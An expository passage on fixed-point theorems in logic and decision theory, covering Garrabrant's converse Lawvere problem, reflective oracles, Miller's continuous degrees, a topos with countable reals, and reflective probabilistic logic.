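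Finding agents that come close to every policy is much easier. We can number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, list all the policies that assign fractions to finitely many opponents and 0 to the rest, and have agent n follow the nth policy on the list. For any policy and any finite set of opponents, some agent then approximates that policy on those opponents as closely as we like, and a program can run all these agents. But the same construction works for the circle, so approximating every policy is not enough to guarantee Lawvere's conclusion. The entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* in nLab, an online reference on category theory, uses the circle to make this point about weakening surjectivity.

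### Spaces that do not work

Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, each policy would belong to exactly one agent, and the agent would depend continuously on the policy. Lawvere's proof would then give every continuous g from [0,1] to itself a fixed point E(a, a) that depends continuously on g. No such choice of fixed points exists, because the fixed point of f_c, the function from the opening section, jumps from about 1/3 to about 2/3 as c passes zero. Szymik's *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (2012) gives a similar family and proves that a convex subset of a Banach space allows a continuous choice of fixed points only if it has a single point.

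A similar argument limits what programs can do even if X exists. Suppose one program could calculate E and another could find an agent that follows any given continuous policy. Given a number c digit by digit, the two programs together could find an agent a with the policy f_c(E(x, x)) and calculate E(a, a), which is a fixed point of f_c. But no program can find a fixed point of f_c for every c. So X might contain an agent for every continuous policy, but if a program can calculate E, no program can find an agent for every such policy.

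Domain theory, which supplies mathematical models of programming languages, contains spaces that can represent all continuous maps from the space to itself. Higuchi describes one whose points are sets of natural numbers. Such a space D would solve Garrabrant's problem if [0,1] were a retract of D, meaning that we could map [0,1] continuously into D and then map D continuously back to [0,1] so that every point of [0,1] returns to where it started. However, [0,1] is not a retract of D. In these spaces we can continuously choose a representative for each map, and therefore a fixed point too. Szymik shows that retracts inherit continuous choices of fixed points, but [0,1] has no such choice.

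Lines, planes and all other manifolds fail for a different reason. Let y₁, y₂, … be a sequence of agents in a manifold X that converges to an agent y. A policy's response pattern is how it responds to these agents, and the distance between two patterns is the largest difference in their probabilities. Every continuous response pattern extends to a continuous policy on all of X, so the agents in X would have to produce every such pattern.

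A manifold is a union of countably many compact pieces, and the agents in each piece produce a compact set of patterns. Such a set cannot contain a ball. If it did, we could take the pattern at the ball's centre and, for each n, change only its response to yₙ by the same small ε. This would give infinitely many patterns in the ball, all at distance ε from one another, which no compact set can contain. By the Baire category theorem, countably many compact sets that contain no balls cannot fill the space of patterns, so some pattern is missing. The same argument rules out unions of countably many manifolds inside a metric space. The argument needs only modest axioms, since ZF proves the Baire category theorem for this space of patterns without the axiom of choice.

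A programmer might prefer to describe an agent by an infinite sequence of bits or natural numbers, where two agents are close if their sequences agree for a long time. For these spaces, the ordinary diagonal argument works after all. Given x and y, read more and more of both sequences until the parts read so far guarantee either that E is below 2/3 or that E is above 1/3. Let R(x, y) be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, with 0 taking precedence if both guarantees arrive together. Continuity of E ensures that the reading stops, and R is continuous because it depends only on what we have read. Now let u be an agent with the policy 1 − R(y, y). Its probabilities are all 0 or 1, and rounding leaves these unchanged, so

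R(u, u) = E(u, u) = 1 − R(u, u),

which is impossible. On a connected space like the line, a continuous function cannot round in this way.

This extends to every complete separable metric space, the usual setting for computability in analysis. Such a space is a continuous image of the space of sequences of natural numbers, so we can name its agents by sequences. Witold Hurewicz proved that if the space is not a union of countably many compact sets, it also contains a closed copy of that sequence space. The rounding argument applies to responses to agents in this copy, because every continuous response to them extends to a policy on the whole space. If the space is a union of countably many compact sets, the argument for manifolds applies when the space has a convergent sequence of distinct points, and counting is enough when it has none. David Simmons had already excluded the locally compact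 spaces of this kind in comments on Garrabrant's post.

Simmons also considered uniform continuity, which means that the precision needed in the inputs depends only on the accuracy wanted in the output, not on the inputs themselves. No metric space works if E and all the policies must be uniformly continuous, because we can always construct a policy that is more sensitive than E. The required precision grows quickly. For example, the first ten bits of an opponent's description have 1,024 possible values, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies that output 0 or 1 based on those bits alone. To distinguish agents with all these policies, E must depend on at least 1,024 bits of an agent's description.

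### Continuous play and fair play

Continuity also limits how well the agents play. A commenter on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* observes that perfect play in matching pennies is discontinuous. Suppose X contains opponents that each choose heads with a fixed probability p, and p varies continuously across them. The player who wants to match should always choose tails if p is below 1/2 and always choose heads if it is above, so the best policy jumps at 1/2.

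But a continuous policy can come close to the best reply. Let the player's probability of heads rise linearly from 0 to 1 as p goes from 1/2 − δ to 1/2 + δ. If p is 1/2 + s, with s between 0 and δ, the player's chance of winning is lower than the best possible by s(δ − s)/δ, which is at most δ/4. The case below 1/2 is symmetric. The objection therefore rules out exact best replies but not near-perfect ones.

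Garrabrant also wanted agents that treat others exactly as others treat them. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017), the two actions are cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot is an agent that cooperates with every opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Surjectivity guarantees only that for every agent A there is an agent A′ that treats everyone as they treat A. It does not guarantee that FairBot exists, because A′ may differ from A.

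Garrabrant therefore proposed a stronger condition, ubiquity. A continuous map from X to the space of policies is ubiquitous if it agrees with every other such map at some point. One such map sends each agent B to the policy "treat every A as A treats B". A ubiquitous map agrees with it at some agent, and that agent is FairBot. We could also construct UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 minus the probability that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot and UnfairBot meet, each cooperates with probability 1/2. Garrabrant notes that reflective oracles already allow a true FairBot.

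No metric space can satisfy this stronger condition. Suppose X had a ubiquitous map, and let T be any continuous map from policies to policies. Applying T to each agent's policy gives another map from X to policies. The two maps would have to agree at some agent, and T would leave that agent's policy unchanged, so every such T would have a fixed point. Now choose a continuous function c on X with small values, and let T replace a policy p by the policy f_{c(x)}(p(x)). A policy that T leaves unchanged must equal 2/3 + c(x) where c(x) is positive and 1/3 + c(x) where it is negative. If X has a limit point, we can choose c to take both signs arbitrarily close to it, which makes the fixed policy discontinuous. If X has no limit point, every function on it is continuous, and Cantor's theorem rules out a ubiquitous map.

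### McCallum's two topologies

Rupert McCallum first announced in a comment on Garrabrant's post that a single enormous space solved the original problem, but withdrew this after Alex Mennen found a flaw. His revised paper, *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020), claims that ZFC proves no space X solves Garrabrant's problem, but that a solution exists if the set of agents has two topologies, a finer one for when agents act and a coarser one for when others observe them.

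McCallum's agents are strings of 0s and 1s of length ω₁. The ordinals extend the natural numbers beyond the finite, and ω₁ is the first ordinal with uncountably many predecessors. We can pick out a small region of agents by fixing any countable initial part of a string in the finer topology, but only finitely many bits in the coarser one. McCallum encodes each policy in a countable string, using the axiom of choice to pick increasing sequences of ordinals that converge to certain countable ordinals.

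Constructing a surjection with two topologies requires neither uncountable strings nor the axiom of choice. Suppose the agents are ordinary infinite bit sequences, with their usual topology as the coarser one. A continuous policy is determined by its values on the countably many sequences that end in zeros forever, so a single bit sequence can encode all these values. Each agent is assigned the policy that its sequence encodes, or the constant policy 0 if the sequence encodes no continuous policy. If the finer topology makes every function continuous, this assignment is a continuous surjection.

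Lawvere's proof is difficult to apply to this surjection because it needs an agent whose policy is g(E(x, x)). Policies must be continuous in the coarser topology, but this function may be continuous only in the finer one. McCallum therefore adds a condition, which Higuchi calls descent: every function that depends continuously on an agent's policy and on the agent in the coarser topology must also be continuous in the coarser topology as a function of the agent alone. Higuchi points out that a continuous surjection does not guarantee this. McCallum does not construct an encoding that satisfies the condition, but writes that the possibility of one "easily follows from the details already given".

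Garrabrant's check with the circle reveals an error in McCallum's argument. McCallum assumes that the space of possible outputs can be shrunk continuously to a point, which is true of the interval but not of the circle, but says that the proof makes no essential use of this assumption. The circle satisfies all the other assumptions, so if the proof were correct, it would also show that a quarter-turn of the circle has a fixed point, which is false.

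The descent condition cannot hold for the interval either. For any policy p, the distance between p and an agent's policy (the largest difference in their probabilities) depends continuously on the agent's policy, so by the descent condition it is continuous in the coarser topology. Since this holds for every p, the surjection is continuous in the coarser topology. McCallum's set of agents is compact in that topology, so the set of policies would be compact too. But it is not compact, because the policies "take the first action if the opponent's nth bit is 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all at distance 1 from one another. This refutes the positive claim as McCallum states it in the general theorem. The paper also gives a weaker topological version of the condition, but that version restricts only which probabilities each policy uses, so it does not make the diagonal function continuous.

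### The claimed proof of impossibility

McCallum's other claim would settle Garrabrant's original question. The proof assumes that a suitable X exists and uses inner models (smaller universes of sets inside the full one) to replace X with a version that belongs to a countable structure M. It then takes a model of RCA₀ that contains a code for M and in which weak König's lemma fails. The proof needs this model to contain a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in the model. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so it should produce a fixed point there, which would be a contradiction.

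No such function exists, because RCA₀ proves Brouwer's theorem for the interval. McCallum relies on Stephen Simpson's textbook proof that Brouwer's theorem implies weak König's lemma, but that proof needs a map from the square to itself.

Replacing the interval with the square would not be enough to repair the argument. The argument would then need a surjection onto policies with values in the square, which Garrabrant's condition does not obviously provide. Also, M contains every set of numbers definable in arithmetic from sets in M, so every continuous map in M from the square to itself has a fixed point in M. A map without a fixed point must therefore come from the part of the larger model outside M, and the proof does not show that a surjection onto the policies in M also covers policies built from that map.

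McCallum's explanation is that Lawvere's proof is constructive, so all the non-constructive content of Brouwer's theorem would have to come from the surjection. In one dimension the theorem has little such content, because the only difficulty is finding a fixed point from the function. A surjection does not have to solve that problem, because it guarantees an agent for each policy without providing a way to find one. A homeomorphism would provide a way, which is why Eisenstat's argument works.

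McCallum also suggested smaller versions in which agents cover every policy computable in polynomial time. One such version, in the post that announced the paper, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, limits the length of the agents' strings to ordinals that a polynomial-time program can represent. Mennen replied that this limit has no effect, because adding enough extra elements to any computable ordering of this kind lets a polynomial-time program handle it. McCallum accepted the correction.

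Garrabrant's problem therefore still appears to be open. Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, described the topological questions as open, and no valid solution seems to have appeared since. Higuchi's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, describes McCallum's approach but does not reproduce or endorse the proofs. A space that solves the original problem cannot be a complete separable metric space, and one that solves the ubiquitous version cannot be a metric space at all.

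## Two countable answers to the same demand

Garrabrant's demand is easier to meet if the agents are programs rather than points of a space. Programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so every function from agents to probabilities is continuous, and by Cantor's theorem no list of agents can cover all of these functions. A computability condition can exclude enough functions for a list of agents to cover the rest. In 2017 Eisenstat proposed such a condition based on reflective oracles. Joseph Miller had already constructed, in 2004 and for a different purpose, a sequence of real numbers that meets a second computability condition.

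### Completing unfinished programs

In Eisenstat's version, which fixes a reflective oracle O, a policy assigns a probability to every agent. The policy qualifies if some program with access to O, given any agent's number n, stops with probability 1 and outputs 1 with exactly the probability the policy assigns to that agent. Eisenstat proves that a single program can act as every agent. Given i and n, it outputs 1 with some probability f(i, n), and for every qualifying policy g there is an i such that f(i, n) = g(n) for all n.

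This is impossible without an oracle. If a program could compute every f(i, n), another could round f(n, n) and do the opposite, so its policy would not be on the list. A universal program, which can run any other program, does not help, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify all of them.

Eisenstat's totalizing lemma completes these programs instead of removing them. It converts program i into a program τ(i) that stops with probability 1 on every input. τ(i) is at least as likely as program i to output 1, and at least as likely to output 0. τ(i) starts with the interval [0,1]. In each round, it queries O on whether program i outputs 1 with probability above the interval's midpoint, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 for a yes or 0 for a no. On tails, it moves to the upper half of the interval after a yes or the lower half after a no, and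 starts another round.

Suppose program i outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.6, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer no at 1/2, so τ(i) outputs 0 in the first round with probability 1/2. It must answer yes at 1/4, so τ(i) outputs 1 in the second round with probability 1/4. At 3/8 it may answer either way, even at random, and the total probability that τ(i) outputs 1 will still be between 0.3 and 0.4. τ(i) needs two rounds on average.

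If program i already stops with probability 1, its probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 add up to 1. Neither can rise without the other falling, so τ(i) has the same probabilities. We can therefore define f(i, n) as the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n, and the list will include every qualifying policy. We can find the agent that follows a policy without a search, since any program for the policy gives the agent's number.

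An oracle of PA degree also completes unfinished programs by guessing consistently, but only if the programs do not query the oracle. A reflective oracle can complete programs that query it, because it may randomize.

A commenter on Eisenstat's post asked why he had not called this kind of universal program by its standard name, the "utm property" (for universal Turing machine). Eisenstat agreed that the name fits.

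The list also satisfies ubiquity, Garrabrant's stronger condition, which no metric space can satisfy. If a program with access to O can carry out a rule that assigns a policy to each agent, then by Kleene's recursion theorem some agent follows the policy that the rule assigns to it. If the rule is "treat every agent as it treats you", this agent is FairBot. The jumps that rule out metric spaces cause no problem here, because the agents are whole numbers.

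### A circular proof of Brouwer's theorem

Lawvere's argument now gives Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension. Let h be a continuous function from the m-dimensional cube to itself. Eisenstat first records h in an ordinary oracle, which lists whether each coordinate of h stays within a given interval throughout a given box, for all intervals with rational endpoints and all boxes with rational corners. He then takes a reflective oracle for programs that can also consult this record. Such a program can apply h to a point even if it can only check whether the point's coordinates exceed given fractions. It finds smaller and smaller boxes around the point, uses the record to narrow down the value of h, and tosses coins, as in the totalizing lemma, to output 1 with the right probability.

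Each agent is now a list of m program numbers, and it responds to another agent with a point of the cube, where each program gives one coordinate. Some agent a responds to every agent x by applying h to x's response to itself. When x is a, this means that a's response to itself is a fixed point of h.

A solution to Garrabrant's topological problem would directly yield only the one-dimensional theorem. Numbered agents remove this limit because one number can encode a list of m numbers.

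Eisenstat calls the proof circular because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The proof still derives fixed points directly from reflective oracles, without the trees used in the equivalence with weak König's lemma.

### A list that no program can escape

Programs can work with a continuous function only through a representation, which supplies approximations to it. Pour-El and Lempp asked whether every continuous function on [0,1] has a simplest representation, one that every other representation can compute. Miller showed in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions* (2004) that some do not. He reduced the question to sequences of numbers in [0,1]. A function can encode a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … by taking the value aₙ/2ⁿ at the point 2⁻ⁿ and following straight lines in between.

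Given a representation of a sequence, Cantor's method produces a number that is not in the sequence. It starts with the interval [0,1] and keeps the lower third if the approximation to a₀ is at least 1/2, and the upper third otherwise. It then does the same with a₁ and the new interval, and continues through the sequence, using better approximations as the intervals shrink. But if a₀ is very close to 1/2, one representation may give an approximation above 1/2 and another an approximation below it, so the missing number can depend on the representation.

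Miller counts a number as computable from a sequence only if a single program produces that number from every representation of the sequence. He proves that some sequence μ contains every number in [0,1] computable from it in this sense.

The proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. For each program e and sequence a, Miller considers e's output on every binary representation of a, and takes the smallest closed interval containing all the values consistent with at least one of these outputs. If e computes the same number x from every representation, the interval contains only x. If e never outputs anything, the interval is [0,1]. A sequence b is an acceptable revision of a if, for every e, b_e lies in the interval for e and a. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a sequence μ that is an acceptable revision of itself. So if e computes x from every representation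 of μ, then μ_e = x. For example, if e computes 1 − a_e from any sequence a, then μ_e must be 1/2.

This sequence has no simplest representation. If it had one, we could compute it from any other representation, and applying Cantor's method to it would always produce the same missing number. For the same reason, no set of natural numbers contains exactly the same information as μ. Miller therefore introduced the continuous degrees, which extend the usual scale of uncomputability for sets to continuous functions and sequences of reals.

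The sequence μ must also contain uncomputable numbers. Miller adapts Orevkov's map to take any sequence of computable numbers and compute a pair of numbers, at least one of which is not in the sequence. No program can always compute a single number that is missing from the sequence. Given the sequence x, 0, 0, …, such a program's output would be a computable function of x, so by the intermediate value theorem it would equal x for some computable x.

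Miller also showed that an oracle can compute a representation of such a sequence if and only if it has PA degree, which is also the power needed to compute a reflective oracle. More generally, suppose a set A can compute a set B. Then A can find a path through every infinite binary tree that B computes if and only if some continuous degree strictly between the degrees of A and B contains no set.

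The sets of natural numbers computable from μ form a model of WKL₀, because for each of these sets, another computes paths through all the trees that the first set computes. Conversely, Miller shows that every countable model of WKL₀ with the ordinary natural numbers arises from a sequence that contains every number in [0,1] computable from that sequence.

### A universe with countably many real numbers

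*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson 2026, first released in 2024) uses μ to construct a topos. A topos is a mathematical universe with its own sets, numbers and functions, in which the law of excluded middle may fail. In this topos, a statement is true if a program can supply evidence for it. Evidence for "A or B" must indicate which one holds, and evidence that something exists must include a description of it. The program may use a representation of μ, but the same program must work with every representation.

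A real number in this universe is therefore a number that some program e can compute from every representation of μ. If the number lies in [0,1], it equals μ_e, so a program given e as a description of the number can return e as its position in μ. The sequence μ thus lists every number in [0,1], and a list of all real numbers follows easily.

Other universes, such as one in which every real number is computable, also contain only countably many real numbers when seen from outside. But those universes do not contain a list of their own real numbers. Bauer and Hanson's topos is the first known to contain such a list.

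Cantor's original 1874 proof fails there. Like the method above, it shrinks an interval to avoid each number in the list in turn. At each step it uses two overlapping tests, one for keeping the lower end of the interval and one for keeping the upper end. When both succeed, we need a way to choose. Excluded middle would allow the rule "use the first test if it succeeds, and otherwise the second". Countable choice, the axiom of choice for a sequence of sets, would let us make all the choices in advance. Neither principle holds in this universe. A program can choose using approximations, but then the final number depends on the representation of μ, so the program does not describe a real number of the universe.

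Cantor's later diagonal argument still shows that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Bauer and Hanson proved, with the help of the AI model Claude, that every number in [0,1] has a binary expansion in this universe. These facts are compatible because no function picks an expansion for every number in the list. Countable choice would supply such a function, and we could then use the expansions to construct a number missing from the list.

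### Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's

Bauer and Hanson also list all infinite sequences of numbers in [0,1]. If program m describes a sequence, an ordinary computation turns m and n into a program for the sequence's nth term, and that program's number gives the term's position in μ. So this universe has a surjection from the natural numbers onto the functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], which is the property Garrabrant wanted for a space of agents. Eisenstat had expected that something like a topos could put his result in this form, but left the details for future work.

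Lawvere's theorem now implies that every function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The same holds for cubes of any finite dimension and for the infinite-dimensional cube, because an infinite sequence of numbers can encode an infinite sequence of points in any of these cubes.

The construction passes Garrabrant's test with the circle. The universe contains a list of all points on the circle, but no list of all infinite sequences of those points, because a quarter-turn of the circle has no fixed point.

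Bauer and Hanson find it "ironic or fascinating" that they need a generalization of Brouwer's theorem to build the universe. As in Eisenstat's proof, the short derivation from Lawvere's theorem is possible only because an earlier fixed-point theorem supplies the list.

### What holds and what fails

In ordinary mathematics, a function that jumps over the diagonal has no fixed point. Bauer and Hanson show that their universe has no functions with jumps, because with such a function one could decide whether any two real numbers are equal, and Cantor's 1874 proof would then work. They do not know whether all functions from the real numbers to themselves are continuous there.

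LLPO has no constructive proof, but it holds in this universe because functions like f_c have fixed points there, and a fixed point of f_c establishes either c ≤ 0 or c ≥ 0. The stronger limited principle of omniscience (LPO) fails there. It states that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s.

The argument against LPO is based on an idea of Miller's. LPO would let us decide whether two irrational numbers are equal by comparing both with every fraction. To decide whether a positive number x equals 1, we could compare x√2 with √2, x√3 with √3, and x√5 with √5. At most one of these products is rational, so at least two of the comparisons work, and we can wait until two agree. We could then decide whether any two real numbers are equal, which is impossible in this universe.

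Compactness of [0,1] fails for some countable coverings by intervals. For any positive ε below 1, we can cover the nth number in the list with an interval of length ε/2ⁿ⁺¹, starting from n = 0. These intervals cover [0,1], but their total length is ε, so no finite number of them can cover it. However, if the intervals in a countable covering have rational endpoints, finitely many of them are enough. Bauer and Hanson prove this with a version of Orevkov's map that has a fixed point only if finitely many of the intervals cover [0,1], and Brouwer's theorem guarantees the fixed point.

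### From a reflective oracle to countable reals

No published work seems to connect the two constructions. Bauer and Hanson cite no work on reflective oracles, and Eisenstat does not cite Miller. But both constructions block diagonal arguments at the same step, when a program has to round a number close to a threshold. The result may be random with a reflective oracle, whereas with Miller's sequence it may depend on the representation, in which case the program does not compute a number from the sequence.

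A recent result about prediction comes close to linking them. Kusum studies what programs can compute from the forecasts of an ideal predictor that has a reflective oracle O. As in Miller's definition, a single program must work with every representation of the forecasts. Kusum proves that any hypothesis computable in this way belongs to the class that programs with access to O generate. For one specially constructed predictor the converse also holds, so the hypotheses computable from its forecasts are exactly those in the class. Kusum stores the probabilities of all these hypotheses in the predictor's forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on. No sequence of observations passes through more than one of these histories, so the new predictor still gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the original gave it.

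Kusum's first argument also applies to Eisenstat's list. Suppose some program computes a number x in [0,1] from every representation of the probabilities f(i, n). A program with access to O can find a binary expansion of each f(i, n) by bisection, whatever the oracle answers at ties, so it can compute x and output 1 with probability x. Eisenstat's list covers this second program, so x is one of the probabilities f(i, n). The list therefore contains every number in [0,1] computable from it, as Miller's sequence does.

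The recursion theorem lets us rearrange the list so that whenever program e computes a number in [0,1] from every representation of the list, that number is in position e. Bauer and Hanson's construction needs a sequence of this form, so every reflective oracle yields a universe in which the real numbers are countable. WKL₀ proves that reflective oracles exist, so it should also prove that Miller's sequences exist. By Miller's results, the sets that programs with a given reflective oracle can decide with probability 1 form a model of WKL₀.

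The reverse direction is less clear. Any oracle that computes a representation of one of Miller's sequences has PA degree, so it can compute some reflective oracle. But the probabilities in the reflective oracle's list need not be the numbers in the original sequence.

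## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities

A reflective oracle predicts what programs output. An agent that reasons about mathematics also needs beliefs about statements that running a program cannot confirm, such as "this program never stops", and it may need beliefs about its own beliefs. A truth predicate would help by letting the agent express the claim that all its beliefs are true. This predicate is a formula True(x) that holds exactly when x is the code number of a true sentence.

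Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Such a theory can form sentences that refer to themselves, including a sentence L that it proves equivalent to "not True('L')". If the theory also proved every sentence φ equivalent to True('φ'), then L would be equivalent to its own negation.

Logicians usually respond with a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth only for the languages below it, or they let some sentences be neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing truth with probability. In its announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes their complaint that if sentences can lack a truth value, many useful statements will lack one, not only the paradoxes.

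### Accurate to within any margin

Let Pr assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence. Pr is coherent over a theory T if it gives every theorem of T probability 1, and if Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. A coherent Pr describes a random choice among the complete theories that extend T, which are the consistent extensions that decide every sentence. One can choose such a theory by going through all sentences in order and adding each one or its negation, with probabilities given by Pr conditional on the earlier choices. Pr(φ) is then the chance that the final theory contains φ.

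The language also contains a symbol P meant to represent Pr. Pr cannot satisfy the desirable condition that, for every sentence φ and all a and b, a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P('φ') < b". To see why, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". Under this condition, Pr(G) is below 1 if and only if Pr gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", and therefore to G itself, which is a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses the same sentence to show that a small set of axioms for probability is inconsistent with the rule "if φ is certain, then it is certain that φ is certain".

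Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction. Their reflection scheme, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* states it, requires that for every sentence φ, including those that mention P, and all fractions a and b,

a < Pr(φ) < b implies Pr(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives an everyday case in which this matters. Alice's boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P('H') < 1/2". If Pr(H) were below 1/2, reflection would give "P('H') < 1/2" probability 1, so Pr(H) would be 1. If Pr(H) were above 1/2, reflection would give "P('H') > 1/2" probability 1, so Pr(H) would be 0. Pr(H) must therefore be 1/2.

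By reflection, Pr assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('H') lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every smaller interval around 1/2 with rational endpoints. But it assigns probability only 1/2 to the statement that P('H') is below 1/2.

Campbell-Moore finds the result interesting but prefers to restate exact introspection with a truth predicate. In one of the systems she develops, a sentence can have an interval of probabilities instead of a single number. The drawback is that some laws of probability fail, since "L or not L" does not have probability 1 when L is the liar sentence.

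### The fixed-point proof

To show that a coherent Pr with this property exists, Christiano and colleagues consider the set A of all distributions coherent over T. Each distribution assigns every sentence a number between 0 and 1, so A is a subset of an infinite-dimensional cube. A is closed, and it is convex because a weighted average of coherent distributions is coherent.

For any Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of distributions in A that are right about Q, in the sense that they give probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b" whenever a < Q(φ) < b. A fixed point of f is right about itself, so it satisfies the reflection scheme. Kakutani's theorem in its infinite-dimensional form supplies a fixed point if three conditions hold:

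- f(Q) is never empty. Some complete theory extends T and contains all the required statements about P, and we can give probability 1 to everything in it. This assumes that T does not rule out any finite list of values for P.
- f(Q) is closed and convex, because averages and limits of distributions that are certain of a statement are also certain of it.
- The graph of f is closed. Suppose Qₙ converges to Q, and Rₙ in f(Qₙ) converges to R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then eventually a < Qₙ(φ) < b, so Rₙ is eventually certain that a < P('φ') < b, and R is too.

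The graph would not be closed if the scheme used closed intervals. For example, Q(φ) can equal 1/2 while every Qₙ(φ) is slightly above 1/2, so no Rₙ has to be certain that P('φ') = 1/2.

### Every instance, but not the general rule

Reflection guarantees accurate beliefs about each sentence separately, but not about all sentences together. For example, G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If Pr(G) were below 1, reflection would make it 1, so Pr(G) is 1 and Pr assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". But for each positive integer n, reflection also makes Pr assign probability 1 to "P('G') > 1 − 1/n". The general statement "P('G') > 1 − 1/n for every n" implies that P('G') is at least 1, so Pr gives it probability 0, although every instance has probability 1.

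*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, an online post, concludes that Pr assigns probability 0 to the set of theories that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. If countably many statements each have probability 1, then they are all true together with probability 1. A theory drawn from Pr therefore describes, with probability 1, a universe in which P('G') is infinitesimally less than 1. Such a universe must contain extra "natural numbers" larger than every ordinary one. The post also constructs a measure on the ordinary theories alone, but it is only finitely additive, so infinitely many statements that each have probability 1 need not all be true together with probability 1.

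We could instead require the probability of "φ(n) for every n" to be the limit of the probabilities that φ(0), …, φ(n) all hold. This is Gaifman's condition, after the logician Haim Gaifman. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that any distribution that is coherent over Peano arithmetic and satisfies the condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Peano arithmetic settles the simplest sentences correctly, and the condition extends the correct values to sentences with more quantifiers, one quantifier at a time. The distribution then amounts to a truth predicate, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines it, and no algorithm can compute it, even with an oracle for the halting set.

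Pr also cannot assign positive probability to the sentence R, "P is coherent over T and satisfies the reflection scheme for all sentences and fractions", as *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves. An argument of this kind uses a sentence K equivalent to "P('R implies K') < 1". Suppose R and K both hold. Since K is equivalent to P('R implies K') < 1, the scheme gives P('K') = 1, and so P('R implies K') = 1 by coherence. This contradicts K. T therefore proves that R and K cannot both hold, so Pr(R and K) = 0 and Pr(R implies K) = 1 − Pr(R). If Pr(R) were positive, Pr(R implies K) would be less than 1, and reflection would give Pr(K) = 1. But then Pr(R) would equal Pr(R and K), which is 0.

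The post's author had hoped that an agent could start with a small positive probability for R and raise it by learning from evidence. Updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

### How much of the proof is needed

Kakutani's theorem provides no way to compute Pr, but Pr is no more uncomputable than a reflective oracle. No source seems to state the exact equivalence, so this section works out the argument for a theory T that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

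As with reflective oracles, a finite calculation can detect any distribution that is not coherent and reflective. If Pr gives a theorem a probability below 1, we can find the proof and read enough digits of the probability to see the error. We can also detect from finitely many digits that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences do not add up correctly. If reflection fails for some φ, a and b, then a < Pr(φ) < b and Pr(a < P('φ') < b) < 1, and we can confirm all these strict inequalities from approximations. The coherent and reflective distributions therefore form an effectively closed set. Since this set is not empty, any oracle of PA degree can compute one of its members, and some members are low and therefore limit computable, as with reflective oracles.

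Less power is not enough, even without reflection. Mercier and colleagues show how to extract a complete theory from any coherent distribution by deciding the sentences in turn, always following a branch with positive probability, just as an equilibrium of the tree game led to a path through the tree. The resulting theory is a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, so it has PA degree.

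Brouwer's theorem and compactness are enough to prove that a solution exists, without Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, an online post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on joint work with Eisenstat, points this out and notes that Shioji and Tanaka prove Kakutani's theorem only in finite dimensions.

Choose n sentences φ₁, …, φₙ and a grid of spacing h in the n-dimensional cube. For each grid point v, take a complete theory that extends T and contains "P('φᵢ') = vᵢ" for every i. Let F(v) be the point whose ith coordinate is 1 if this theory contains φᵢ and 0 if not. Divide the cube into simplices (triangles, when n is 2) with corners on the grid, and extend F linearly across each one. By Brouwer's theorem, F has a fixed point x, which is a weighted average of the corners of its simplex. If we pick one of the theories at those corners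 at random, using these weights as probabilities, then φᵢ has probability xᵢ, and P('φᵢ') is certain to be within h of xᵢ.

For Alice's sentence H and a grid of tenths, the theories at 0.4 and below contain H, and those at 0.5 and above contain its negation. F falls from 1 to 0 between 0.4 and 0.5 and crosses the diagonal at 5/11, or about 0.45. So the distribution assigns probability 5/11 to a theory in which P('H') is 0.4 and H is true, and 6/11 to one in which P('H') is 0.5 and H is false. As the grid gets finer, the probability of H approaches 1/2.

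Refining the grid and lengthening the list of sentences gives distributions that satisfy more of the scheme with less error, and compactness then gives one that satisfies all of it exactly. WKL₀ proves every step, including the existence of the complete theories. Conversely, a coherent distribution yields a complete theory, and over RCA₀ the claim that every consistent theory has a complete extension is equivalent to weak König's lemma. The existence of coherent reflective distributions therefore has the same strength as Brouwer's theorem.

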